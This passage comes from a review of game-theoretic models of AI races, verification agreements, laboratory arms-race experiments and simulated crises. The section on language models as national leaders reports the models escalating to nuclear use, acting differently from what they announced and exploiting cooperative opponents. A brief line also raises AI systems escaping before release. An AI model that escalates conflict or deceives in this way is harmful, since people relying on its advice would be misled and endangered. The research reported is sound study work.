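Deploying first is always better by 72. In the lower two rows both states would prefer that nobody deployed, but neither can bring that about alone. A state deploys at an expected loss over a range of prizes that Tan calls the "suicide region". With *D* at 1,000 this range runs from 10 to 260, and with *D* at 10,000 it extends to 2,510. A worse catastrophe therefore makes deploying a mistake in more cases but does not prevent it in any of them.

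A state that thinks itself the more careful developer has even more reason to hurry. If it believes its own system has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance, being first also reduces the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points. That reduction is worth 50 if *D* is 1,000 and 500 if *D* is 10,000, so the states most worried about catastrophe could be the quickest to deploy. Tan does not discuss the opposite belief, but the same arithmetic implies that a large enough *D* would deter a state that thought its rival more careful.

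Tan also expects a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, to do little to slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. This follows directly from the cancellation if the disaster only showed that a catastrophe would be worse than people had thought. If it showed that the systems were less safe than believed, it would have some effect. In the example, a fall in π from 80% to 20% would raise the smallest prize that would justify deployment from 10 to 40, still well below the actual prize of 100.

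In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, Tan finds that a larger *D* does deter a first strike. The results differ because the two cases make different assumptions about the rival. The nuclear state survives if it waits, whereas in the AGI race the rival deploys if the state waits. A government that was certain its nuclear rival was about to strike would also expect disaster either way, so more destructive weapons would deter it less. Schelling and Jervis described this fear of an imminent strike.

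As in Tan's argument, the cost of catastrophe cancels out in the model of Abraham and colleagues when the rival accelerates, which is the right-hand column of their table. Tan acknowledges that their model covers the choice made before a race begins, while the cancellation argument takes the rival's acceleration as given. The two results are therefore compatible. Shared danger can help prevent a race, but under these assumptions it cannot stop one that both sides expect to continue.

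Tan proposes changing the payoffs. If *D* is 1,000, giving the loser 49% of the prize would remove the incentive to deploy too early. Alternatively, a developer could post collateral that it would forfeit if it deployed a system without independent safety certification. The collateral would have to be twice *D* to have the full effect. Tan admits this is impossible for a global catastrophe, although smaller sums would help. For states, there is also no authority to hold their collateral or share out the prize.

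### When rivals can slow down and speed up again

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, working paper, September 2026) models two firms developing AI. Each can see the other's capability and change its own speed at any time, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at less than full speed. There is no risk while neither firm's AI is ahead of safety research. Once either firm's AI is ahead, both firms face some risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk may increase as the gap between the more capable AI and safety research widens.

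The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, firms that are level with each other keep in step with safety research, or pause to let it catch up if they are somewhat ahead of it. If one firm is behind under pacing, it races to draw level, and the leader decides when to stop and wait for its rival.

Suppose full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 30%, both continuously compounded, and safety research moves at half of full speed. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety research. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, is the same however far development is ahead of safety research.

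- Below a hazard of 5% a year, the extra growth from racing outweighs the danger, and firms that start level with safety research cannot sustain pacing.
- Between 5% and 20%, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above 20%, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. A leader that slows to half speed gives up 20 percentage points of growth a year, but it avoids all risk until its rival catches up, so it does better to slow down for a while even if the rival never will.

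In general, the two limits are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, where α is the rate at which a firm's development raises its own profits, β is the rate at which it lowers its rival's profits, and *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

In the middle range, the outcome can depend on small differences in payoff. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader faces a rival that always races. If the leader slowed down until the rival caught up and then raced again, its payoff would be only about 1.5% lower than if it raced throughout, but that difference is enough to make it race. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the same leader would slow down.

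Pacing also depends on how much capability the firms have already built up, because systems that are ahead of safety research remain dangerous during a pause. With a hazard of 10% a year and a discount rate of 15% a year, two equally advanced firms will pause for up to 3.2 years if they are less than about 1.6 years of full-speed work ahead of safety research. If they are further ahead, a pause would mean too much lost growth and continued risk, so they keep racing. Capability that grows too far before anyone becomes worried can therefore prevent restraint, even at a hazard high enough to have supported it earlier.

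Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms and say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government would lose much more than profits in a disaster, which by their reasoning should make pacing easier. But their model does not include a decisive strategic advantage. In it, a firm that falls behind keeps earning and can catch up, whereas a state might fear never catching up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which builds on their work, divides the incentive to race into parts due to impatience, disregard for the risk imposed on others, and the contest itself. Fear of a decisive advantage would add to the contest part, the part most likely to differ between firms and states.

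### Whether holding back makes the catastrophe less likely

| Model | Players and choices | Timing | What greater danger does | Whether one side's restraint reduces the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Two countries; baseline or accelerated development | One simultaneous choice, or one in each round until AGI arrives | Makes mutual restraint an equilibrium once the expected cost exceeds the gain from accelerating alone | Only if the other side also holds back |
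| Tan | Two states; deploy or wait | At the end of the race; the first deployment ends the game | Does not affect the decision to deploy | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms; any speed up to a maximum | Continuous; each can react to the other | Moves the outcome from racing, to racing or pacing, to pacing | Yes, if that side is ahead |

The last column largely explains why Tan's result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends on the most capable system, so a leader that slows down immediately makes both firms safer. In Tan's model, more time for safety research makes AGI safer, but at any given moment the risk is the same whichever state deploys, so a state that declines to deploy leaves its rival to take the same risk.

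Tan's example can give a different result if the rival would test its system for longer when it did not fear being overtaken. Suppose the system's chance of being safe rose from 80% to 90% if the other state waited. Waiting would then bring −0.1 × *D*, while deploying first would bring 72 − 0.2 × *D*. The catastrophe no longer cancels out, and waiting is better if *D* is above 720.

The reverse is true in Fudenberg and Koh's model for a firm that is level with a racing rival or behind it. If that firm stops, its rival keeps raising the hazard, so stopping achieves nothing unless the rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits a race with a clear leader, whose pause would reduce the danger until the other side caught up, while Tan's fits a race between two states that are nearly level and both almost ready to deploy.

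In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states choose once between racing and pausing. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that wins after pausing has none. They measure the harm from losing control, *C*, relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

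For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give the same sequence of outcomes as Fudenberg and Koh's model. If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they may both race or both pause, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 8.9, each does better to pause even if its rival races. These figures assume that a small lead in capability greatly improves a state's chance of winning. If the outcome of the race is less predictable, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If the loser of a safe race would get 30% of the winner's payoff, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

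Unequal states can end up in a one-sided race. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the shared danger deters only the leader. It pauses because it expects to win anyway, while the weaker state races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake.

The upper limit of 8.9 depends on an unusual definition of a pause. In the model, a pausing state can still win, and it does so 18% of the time against an equally strong rival that keeps racing. Pausing therefore reduces the overall chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, and *C* must be very large for so small a reduction to be worth the sacrifice. If a pause meant stopping work altogether, the pausing state could not win, the catastrophe would cancel out as it does for Tan, and no value of *C* would lead a state to pause alone. The lower limit, above which two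 states can pause together, would rise only from about 1.6 to about 2.3, provided that each state still valued a joint pause as highly as the model assumes. The lower limit is therefore the more useful result for an agreement between governments.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states' estimates of *C* are rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but not that any government thinks losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Roussel and colleagues also write that competition still dominates.

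### What hidden progress does

Companies and governments can use AI systems internally before outsiders know about them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by hiding a firm's progress from its rival for a fixed time, until the firm deploys the system. A firm that secretly stops pacing can build a lead before its rival reacts.

If the hazard is too low, firms cannot sustain pacing even with a very short delay. If it is high enough to rule out racing in the original model, they can sustain it with any delay. In between, there is a longest delay that pacing can survive. In the example with limits of 5% and 20%, and with the same discount rate of 15%, it is

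- about 8 months if the hazard is 6% a year;
- about 2 years if it is 8%;
- about 3 years and 4 months if it is 10%.

Greater shared danger can therefore partly make up for poor monitoring, because a hidden lead is worth less if it is likely to end in disaster. These figures probably overstate the tolerable delay for real AI, because in the model a system does no harm and earns nothing until its developer deploys it, whereas a real system could escape and do harm before its release. Fudenberg and Koh's companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines delayed information in a different race, in which a firm that stops cannot start again and may not learn immediately that its rival has stopped.

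These results favour openness, but an older model suggests that openness can be dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that each choose how much effort to spend on safety, knowing that it slows them down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that the three researchers compared situations in which teams know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's. They found that more information could increase the risk of disaster.

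Suppose two teams have capabilities anywhere between 0 and 0.6, and each unit of safety reduces a team's capability by one unit. The team with more capability left wins, and its safety level is the probability that its system avoids disaster. Each team regards a safe victory by its rival as no better than a disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can choose a safety level no higher than its lead, because otherwise its rival could win by choosing zero safety. The average lead is 0.2, so the average risk of disaster is 80%. If neither team knows even its own capability, neither can tell how much safety it must give up to win, and a small cut in safety improves its chances only slightly. Both then choose a safety level of 0.3, so the risk is 70%.

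Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later studied races in which states do not know each other's capabilities, and reached a more favourable view of openness. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises their finding that making capabilities public reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners on safety makes victory almost certain. The example above is close to this exception, because the loser gains nothing from a safe outcome and a team that cuts just enough safety to overtake its rival is sure to win.

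The effect of openness also depends on whether the two sides are holding back or already racing when they learn about each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of being found out discourages each side from breaking a pattern of restraint. In the 2016 model, the teams are already racing, and they use information about each other to judge how much safety they must sacrifice to win. Tan expects monitoring to have both effects at different stages. A state that knows its rival is years from AGI has time to be careful, but one that learns its rival is almost ready may rush out an unsafe system.

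### How fast an agreement has to detect cheating

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose AI chips with a built-in security processor that could prove what the chips had been used for, or block forbidden uses. To test whether an agreement based on such chips would last, they model two states that can keep it or secretly break it. Once a state discovers that the other has cheated, it abandons the agreement too, and both race.

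Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. Winning the race is worth *U*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the race has a probability *d* of ending in catastrophe, and the cheating state would otherwise win with probability *w*, cheating pays when

*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* > 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a *U* of at most 1.5 and a *d* of at least 10%. They base their figure for *d* partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. With a *U* of 1.5 and a *d* of 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if *w* is above 74%.

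Fast detection keeps *w* close to 50%, because the other state can respond before the cheater has gained much of a lead. Suppose each month of undetected cheating adds four percentage points to *w*. A state that expects its rival to detect cheating after one month would have a 54% chance of winning if it cheated. Cheating is then worth 0.73 to it, so it keeps the agreement. If it expects detection to take nine months, its chance is 86%, cheating is worth 1.16, and it breaks the agreement. The table gives the longest detection delay an agreement could survive under this assumption.

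| Value of winning *U* | Chance of catastrophe *d* | Cheating pays if *w* is above | Longest safe delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 30% | 95% | 11 months |
| 2 | 10% | 56% | 6 weeks |
| 2 | 33% | 75% | 6 months |
| 3 | 10% | 37% | None |

In the last row, a state gains by cheating even if the other state finds out at once. So even if inspectors were fast enough to keep an agreement stable at first, it could become unstable if more capable AI raised the value of winning without making catastrophe much more likely. Deterrence by sabotage may also work only for a limited time.

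If the chance of catastrophe is above 1 − 1/*U*, cheating does not benefit even a state that is sure to win the race. This threshold is 33% if *U* is 1.5, 50% if it is 2 and 67% if it is 3. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/*U*, which does not follow from their formula. For a *U* of 3, that would be only 33%, which would make a fragile agreement look safe.

In the model, defeat by a rival is also no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and that this makes cheating more tempting. If a safe defeat were worth 0.3, a state in the first row of the table would gain from cheating once *w* was above 68%, and the longest safe delay would fall from 6 months to about four and a half.

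A state that is already ahead may not want to sign. With the values in the first row, a leader with an 80% chance of winning the race would value staying outside the agreement at 1.08, slightly more than the 1 it would get by joining. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker state could offer concessions to make up the difference. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Eoghan Stafford and Trager in which a leader that is far enough ahead instead shares some of its technology if the weaker state drops out of the race.

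The design of the chips affects what happens when an agreement fails. If the chips only report how they are used, a state can break the rules, but its rival finds out quickly. Both states would still have large stocks of unrestricted computing power, which they could use for forbidden projects as soon as the agreement collapsed. Chips that block forbidden uses make cheating harder, but a state that found a way around the block could build up a larger lead, because its rival's chips would still be restricted.

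## Experiments with people and simulated crises with language models

Several of the models above depend on how people act when they are unsure of each other. Laboratory experiments can test this by changing one feature of a simplified conflict and seeing whether more people attack. Simulated crises played by experts or language models look more like real decisions, but they make it harder to tell what caused an attack.

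### Striking out of fear

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, designed a game in which two players build up earnings over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other in any round. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns very little from then on, and can no longer strike. The attacker gets none of the money, only safety from being struck later. Players who cared only about money, and expected the same of each other, would never strike.

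Abbink and de Haan's experiment used four treatments to separate spite, fear of spite, and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust reduced hostility considerably. Fear led up to 80% of subjects to strike, according to a later summary by Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) in *Arms Races and Conflict*.

This game has the same structure as Schelling's example of the householder and the burglar, with money instead of guns. It is an extreme case because a victim loses almost everything, while a player who holds back gives up nothing, so even a little doubt about the other player can lead to an attack. The 80% figure shows that fear alone can cause attacks, but not how often it does when holding back has larger rewards.

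### An arms race in the laboratory

Abbink and colleagues then added weapons to the game. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2021), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, published the final version in the *Economic Journal*. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between A$1.70 and A$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for A$1, which became usable in the next round. In any round, a player could pay A$1.50 to strike. The result depended only on who had more rockets:

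- a player with more rockets than the rival knocked out the rival;
- a player with fewer knocked out only itself;
- if both had the same number, a strike knocked out both.

A player who was knocked out lost all earlier winnings, received only 10% of later ones, and could not strike again.

Game theory predicts that players who care only about money will never strike. In the last round, a strike costs A$1.50 and earns nothing, so they won't make one. Rockets bought in round 12 are therefore useless, and the same reasoning rules out strikes and rockets in every earlier round.

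| Version of the game | Pairs with a strike | Share | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible stocks | 13 of 29 | 45% | A$7.22 |
| Hidden stocks | 3 of 29 | 10% | A$7.60 |
| Visible stocks, one player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 | 70% | A$2.43 |
| The same, with trade | 7 of 26 | 27% | A$3.27 |

With visible stocks, none of the 29 pairs did what the theory predicts. In 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket in every round, and all 12 stayed at peace. In the other 17, one player got ahead at some point, and 13 of these pairs ended in a strike. Nine of the 13 attackers struck as soon as they had the lead.

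A little fear of being struck is enough to explain this. Suppose the lottery pays A$2.50 a round. A player knocked out after six rounds loses the A$15 already earned and A$13.50 of the A$15 still to come. A player who is ahead can remove this risk by striking, which costs A$1.50 and is worth it if the chance of being overtaken and struck later is above about 5%. Players may also strike to save money if they would otherwise buy two more rockets to stay ahead.

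The players' explanations mostly suggest that they acted out of fear. Among those who bought rockets in the first two versions, 82% said afterwards that they had wanted insurance against being struck, and fewer than 5% said they had wanted to strike. But three of the 13 strikes came in the last round, when safety no longer mattered, so spite may have played some role.

These strikes were preventive rather than preemptive. A player with more rockets is safe for the moment, since a rival with fewer can only destroy itself, but the rival could catch up. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the fear of losing a lead than about the fear of an imminent surprise attack.

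### Secrecy, imbalance and trade

Hiding the stocks cut strikes from 45% of pairs to 10%. All three strikes with hidden stocks knocked out both players, and one attacker later admitted striking by mistake. In 16 pairs, one player was ahead without knowing it, and neither player struck. Players spent about as much on rockets as when stocks were visible, but they could no longer know when a strike was safe.

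This supports Baliga and Sjöström's idea that doubt about a rival's weapons can protect a weak state. It is also consistent with the claim that strategic uncertainty endangers peace. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, the two sides know each other's arsenals but are unsure what the other will do, so waiting is dangerous. Attacking was dangerous for the students with hidden stocks because they did not know whether their own attack would work.

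The experiment compares complete openness with complete secrecy, and real governments are somewhere in between. If a government's spies discovered that it was ahead, it would be in much the same position as a leading player when stocks are visible, while its rival might still be relying on secrecy for protection.

Giving one player a head start of half a rocket raised the share of pairs with a strike to 70%, although the difference from the first version is only just statistically significant. Players buy whole rockets, so the two players could never have equal numbers. Nine of the players who started ahead struck in the first round. In four other pairs, the player who started ahead neither armed nor struck in the first round, and the other player overtook them and knocked them out.

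The experiment does not fairly test the theory that inequality can make peace safer. It gives equal players a perfect second-strike capability, but when players are unequal, an advantage of just half a rocket lets the stronger one disarm the other completely with a single strike. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, peace is fragile at every level of armament if a surprise attack disarms its victim.

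Of the nine pairs that stayed at peace despite the imbalance, seven kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets, while 15 of the 21 strikes occurred when the players were only half a rocket apart. A wide gap gives the leader time to see the rival's next purchase before deciding what to do. If a player leads by half a rocket and skips one purchase, the rival can be ahead in the next round, but a player who leads by one and a half is still ahead after the rival buys.

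This resembles the restrained superiority that Chassang and Padro i Miquel recommend. In three of the seven pairs, the weaker player bought no rockets. In two others, the player who started behind took the lead and then kept the gap wide. But nine pairs is a very small sample, and peace could have partly caused the gap, since players who are not struck early have more rounds to build one.

In the last version, the two players could also share A$7 in each round if they agreed on a division within 60 seconds. Most agreed to take A$3.50 each. If they failed to agree, each received only the lottery payment. A strike permanently ended the trading. Adding trade cut the share of pairs with a strike from 70% to 27%, as the theory predicts when peace becomes more valuable. By the earlier calculation, a strike after six rounds would cost A$7.50 in this version, including lost trade, and would be worth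 making only if the chance of being struck later was above about 19%, compared with 5% without trade.

Trade also made the gap in rockets less important. Of the 19 peaceful pairs, eight stayed only half a rocket apart in almost every round, and in four of these neither player bought any rockets. Trust may have contributed as well as the money. Abbink and colleagues think that players who made a deal in every round came to trust each other, because each deal was further evidence that the other was willing to cooperate.

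### When more weapons make a fight more destructive

A strike in this game does the same damage whether each side has one rocket or twelve. The experiment therefore tests the effects of the balance between the two stocks and of what the players know about them, but not what happens when larger stocks make war more destructive. Smith, Houser and colleagues tested this last question in *The Costs of Conflict*, with 108 students at George Mason University in the United States.

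In each match, two players competed for a prize worth 100 per round. Each bought up to five units of arms, saw how many the other had bought, and then chose to cooperate or fight. Their choices held for the rest of the match, which lasted four rounds on average. If both cooperated, they divided the prize in proportion to their arms but paid for the arms again every round. If either chose to fight, they paid for their arms only once, and one of them won whatever the fight had not destroyed. The player with more arms was more likely to win.

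In one version, a fight destroyed 10 of the prize for each unit of arms. In the other, it destroyed 10 in total, however many arms the players had. Suppose each player has two units, at a price of 10 per unit. Over four rounds, cooperation is worth 120 to each player. Fighting is worth 100 on average in the first version and 160 in the second.

Players chose to fight 37.5% of the time when destruction grew with arms, and 72.4% of the time when it did not. In the first version, they bought about three units each, so a typical fight destroyed about 60% of the prize instead of 10%. This is good evidence that people are less willing to start a fight that will destroy more. Deterrence was still far from complete, although the theory predicts no fighting in the first version.

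The experiment leaves out the fear of being attacked first. If either player chooses to fight, they fight, and the odds of winning are the same whoever chose it. A player who expects an attack therefore gains nothing by attacking too, so there is no preemptive incentive, only a predatory one. Chassang and Padro i Miquel also expect more weapons to help cooperation in that situation.

Smith and colleagues also tripled the price of arms in the version where destruction grew with arms. Players bought about two units instead of three, and the share of choices to fight rose to 55%. Smith and colleagues see this as further evidence that weapons deter, since fewer weapons make a fight less destructive. But more expensive arms also make peace more expensive, because players have to keep paying for them, and this alone could explain the result. Where destruction grew with arms, once the price was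 taken into account, the number of units players bought had no measurable effect on whether they chose to fight. At the higher price, players also often made losses, which the rules rounded up to zero, and this may have encouraged some of them to take risks.

Neither experiment combines growing destructive power with an advantage for whoever strikes first, so neither tests Chassang and Padro i Miquel's most distinctive prediction, that peace is most fragile at moderate stocks.

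### What being betrayed costs

That prediction depends on a more easily tested claim that, under strategic uncertainty, a worse payoff for the victim of a defection makes people less willing to cooperate.

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, ran an experiment based on a currency crisis. Each player chose between a safe payment and joining an attack on a currency, which paid only if enough others joined. Joining the attack therefore has the same role as peace in a stag hunt. Some groups saw exactly how many players were needed, and in others each player had a private estimate of that number with a small error.

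In both cases, most players used a cutoff, as the theory of global games predicts, and the cutoffs moved with the payoffs in the expected direction. Players who all had the same exact information coordinated on the risky option somewhat more often, but the difference was much smaller than the theory predicts. People seem to be unsure what others will do even when they share the same facts. The difference between complete information and strategic uncertainty is therefore probably smaller in practice than in theory, and the victim's payoff can matter even when both sides know all the payoffs.

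Repeated prisoner's dilemmas give more direct evidence. Let *T* be the payoff from betraying a cooperative partner, *R* the payoff when both cooperate, *P* the payoff when both defect, and *S* the payoff of the one who is betrayed. According to the standard theory, cooperation can last if the discount factor is at least

(*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposed a stricter threshold that includes *S*:

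(*T* − *R* + *P* − *S*)/(*T* − *S*).

In the mutual sabotage game used earlier to illustrate Root's argument, *T* is 12, *R* is 10, *P* is 5 and *S* is 2. The standard threshold is 0.29 and the stricter one is 0.5. If only *S* changes, falling to −10, the standard threshold stays the same but the stricter one rises to 0.77. Blonski and colleagues found in experiments that people cooperated less when betrayal hurt the victim more, and that the stricter threshold predicted cooperation better.

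The stricter threshold is Chassang and Padro i Miquel's threshold under strategic uncertainty, applied to a game in which one betrayal leads to permanent defection. These experiments therefore support the part of their model that allows more weapons to endanger peace. They don't show that more weapons do endanger peace, because that also depends on whether growing stocks hurt the victim more than the attacker.

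*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) reviewed many such experiments and reached a similar conclusion. Cooperation is rare when it cannot be an equilibrium, and it often fails to develop even when it can. It becomes common only if it remains worthwhile despite considerable doubt about whether the other player will cooperate. The amount of doubt that cooperation can withstand is the same measure of fragility that predicted behaviour in the stag hunt experiments.

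### Language models as national leaders

Unlike the students in these experiments, leaders in a crisis don't know exactly what they would gain or lose from each outcome, and they have many more options than attacking or holding back. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated such crises using language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. One state had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader inclined to take risks.

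Each model played six games against each other model and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included tests of an alliance, competition for resources, fear of a first strike, and threats to a regime's survival. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to an all-out nuclear launch, and both sides chose at the same time. Occasionally, an "accident" replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. The simulation therefore included both strategic uncertainty and the kind of mistake that worried Schelling.

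The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited use on or near a battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%), according to *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, a critical essay by League and Dawson (2026). Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but occurred. Payne also found that threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model ever made concessions or withdrew, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

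Conflict escalated faster when both sides had high credibility, which seems to contradict deterrence theory directly. The definition of credibility may partly explain this finding. If a model gains credibility by doing what it has announced, two models that announce attacks and carry them out will both be credible while the crisis gets worse.

Deadlines changed the results a great deal. Claude won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. Payne describes one model as apparently passive in open-ended scenarios but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which players show restraint now because they value future peace. But there were so few games that one or two different results would change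 these percentages considerably.

### What caused the escalation

League and Dawson ran their own wargame and at first found much less escalation. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute, and AI players set their own aims for each side. They avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used.

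The second run comes close to directly testing the effect of a growing capability stock, because it gave one side more weapons without changing its aims. The extra weapons did not lead to escalation, but a new objective did. League and Dawson suggest that escalation in such games may depend on the objectives players are given rather than on any aggressive tendency in the models. In the theory's terms, an order to win makes a peaceful compromise worth less and so increases the predatory incentive.

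League and Dawson played each version only a few times and do not claim to have proved this. Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, either of which could explain the lower escalation. Its players began without set goals, and they could describe any move instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson report another explanation, from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who argue that the texts used to train language models contain far more reasoning about coercion and nuclear war than about de-escalation. If they are right, the models may be reproducing the strategic literature, which would make their behaviour weak evidence about how real leaders would act.

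*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a guest commentary, questions whether the study is relevant to real decisions. It argues that no government is likely to let an AI system decide on a nuclear launch, because there is no training data from nuclear wars, an enemy could try to manipulate the system's inputs, and leaders do not want to give up their most important decision. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have this authority.

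This objection is convincing for launch decisions, but less convincing for advice and for smaller decisions earlier in a crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions the concern that defence planners could come to rely on brittle recommendations whose reasoning they cannot inspect. AI Frontiers replies that leaders would not blindly follow such advice against their own judgement. Even if they didn't, a biased assessment of a rival's plans could influence that judgement before they made any decision.

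### Games with expert players

Simulations with human experts avoid the problem of training data. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game about whether the United States or China might attack the other's AI programme to gain a lead or stop the other from reaching AGI first. The attacks could use military force, cyberweapons or other means outside normal peacetime politics.

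Breakwater is meant to explore when competitors would resort to such attacks, how their beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. A game could, for example, test Pruet and colleagues' argument about gradual and abrupt progress by giving groups different forecasts. RAND presents the results of the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so they are more useful for deciding what to test next than for estimating how likely an attack is.

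RAND also runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one of its scenarios, "Two Moonshots". Participants face an acute crisis for American national or economic security, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads them in working out what it means. Such exercises can help show how advisers interpret a situation nobody has been in before.

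How states interpret each other's actions can matter as much as the payoffs. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a private crisis simulation he helped organise, in which the American team believed it was signalling restraint but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. This misunderstanding is an example of strategic uncertainty. The student experiments cannot detect misunderstandings of this kind because every strike in them is unambiguous.

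### What each kind of player can stand in for

Students can stand in for people in general when the choice is well defined and real money is at stake. A mechanism that depends only on ordinary caution or fear should appear in their behaviour, and researchers can repeat the game often enough to rule out chance. Students are poor substitutes for governments, which have intelligence services, military staffs and domestic opponents. Abbink and colleagues suggest that leaders with expert advisers might come closer to the peaceful outcome that theory predicts, but add that even slight doubt about each other's rationality could undo it. Unlike the students, governments also have real disputes, which could make them more likely to fight.

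Experts can stand in for officials in studies of how a government would read an ambiguous move or which options it would consider. They are less useful for estimating how often war would break out, because experts are scarce, so each game is played only a few times, and nobody suffers if a simulated war goes badly. League and Dawson also point out that wargames encourage players to act, whereas real governments often do nothing. A high rate of attacks in a wargame may therefore partly result from the format.

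Experiments with language models can reliably show only how the models themselves behave, as possible advisers or decision aids. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that gave language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was presented. They also failed to reflect differences between the players they were supposed to represent. Models also differ from one another. In an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, Payne and a colleague found that Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when they lost heavily by doing so.

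The great advantage of simulating crises with language models is that researchers can run the same crisis hundreds of times and change one feature at a time. They could, for example, increase both sides' stocks of dangerous AI capability step by step while keeping each side's objectives fixed, then repeat the series with and without an advantage for striking first. The results would apply only to the models tested, unless human players behaved the same way in a smaller set of the same games.

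## What the record of arms races and nuclear weapons shows

Governments in a real crisis have more at stake than students or language models in an experiment, but researchers can't choose which governments arm. So when weapons and war go together in the historical record, either may have caused the other, or something else may have caused both. Most statistical studies cover arms races between major powers or the possession of nuclear weapons.

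### Arms races and escalation

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. To decide whether an arms race had preceded a dispute, he smoothed out the ups and downs in each side's military spending, measured how fast it was growing, and multiplied the two growth rates. Of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race, 23 escalated to war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

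Critics soon objected to his coding. Weede (1980) published a short comment, and Diehl (1983) tried to replicate his result. Wallace had divided large wars into pairs of states, so the two world wars supplied most of his evidence. A war between alliances of two and three powers counts as six wars under this method, although the six did not start independently. Another problem was that his index multiplied the two sides' rates of spending growth, so a one-sided build-up could look like a race. Growth of 25% a year on one side and 4% on the other gives the same product as 10% on each.

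Diehl changed the coding and the index and examined 86 disputes from 1816 to 1970. Of the 12 that followed a mutual build-up, 3 escalated to war, compared with 10 of the other 74. He concluded that arms races and escalation had no apparent relationship, and pointed out that almost 77% of the wars had no arms race before them. That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because 86% of all the disputes had no arms race before them.

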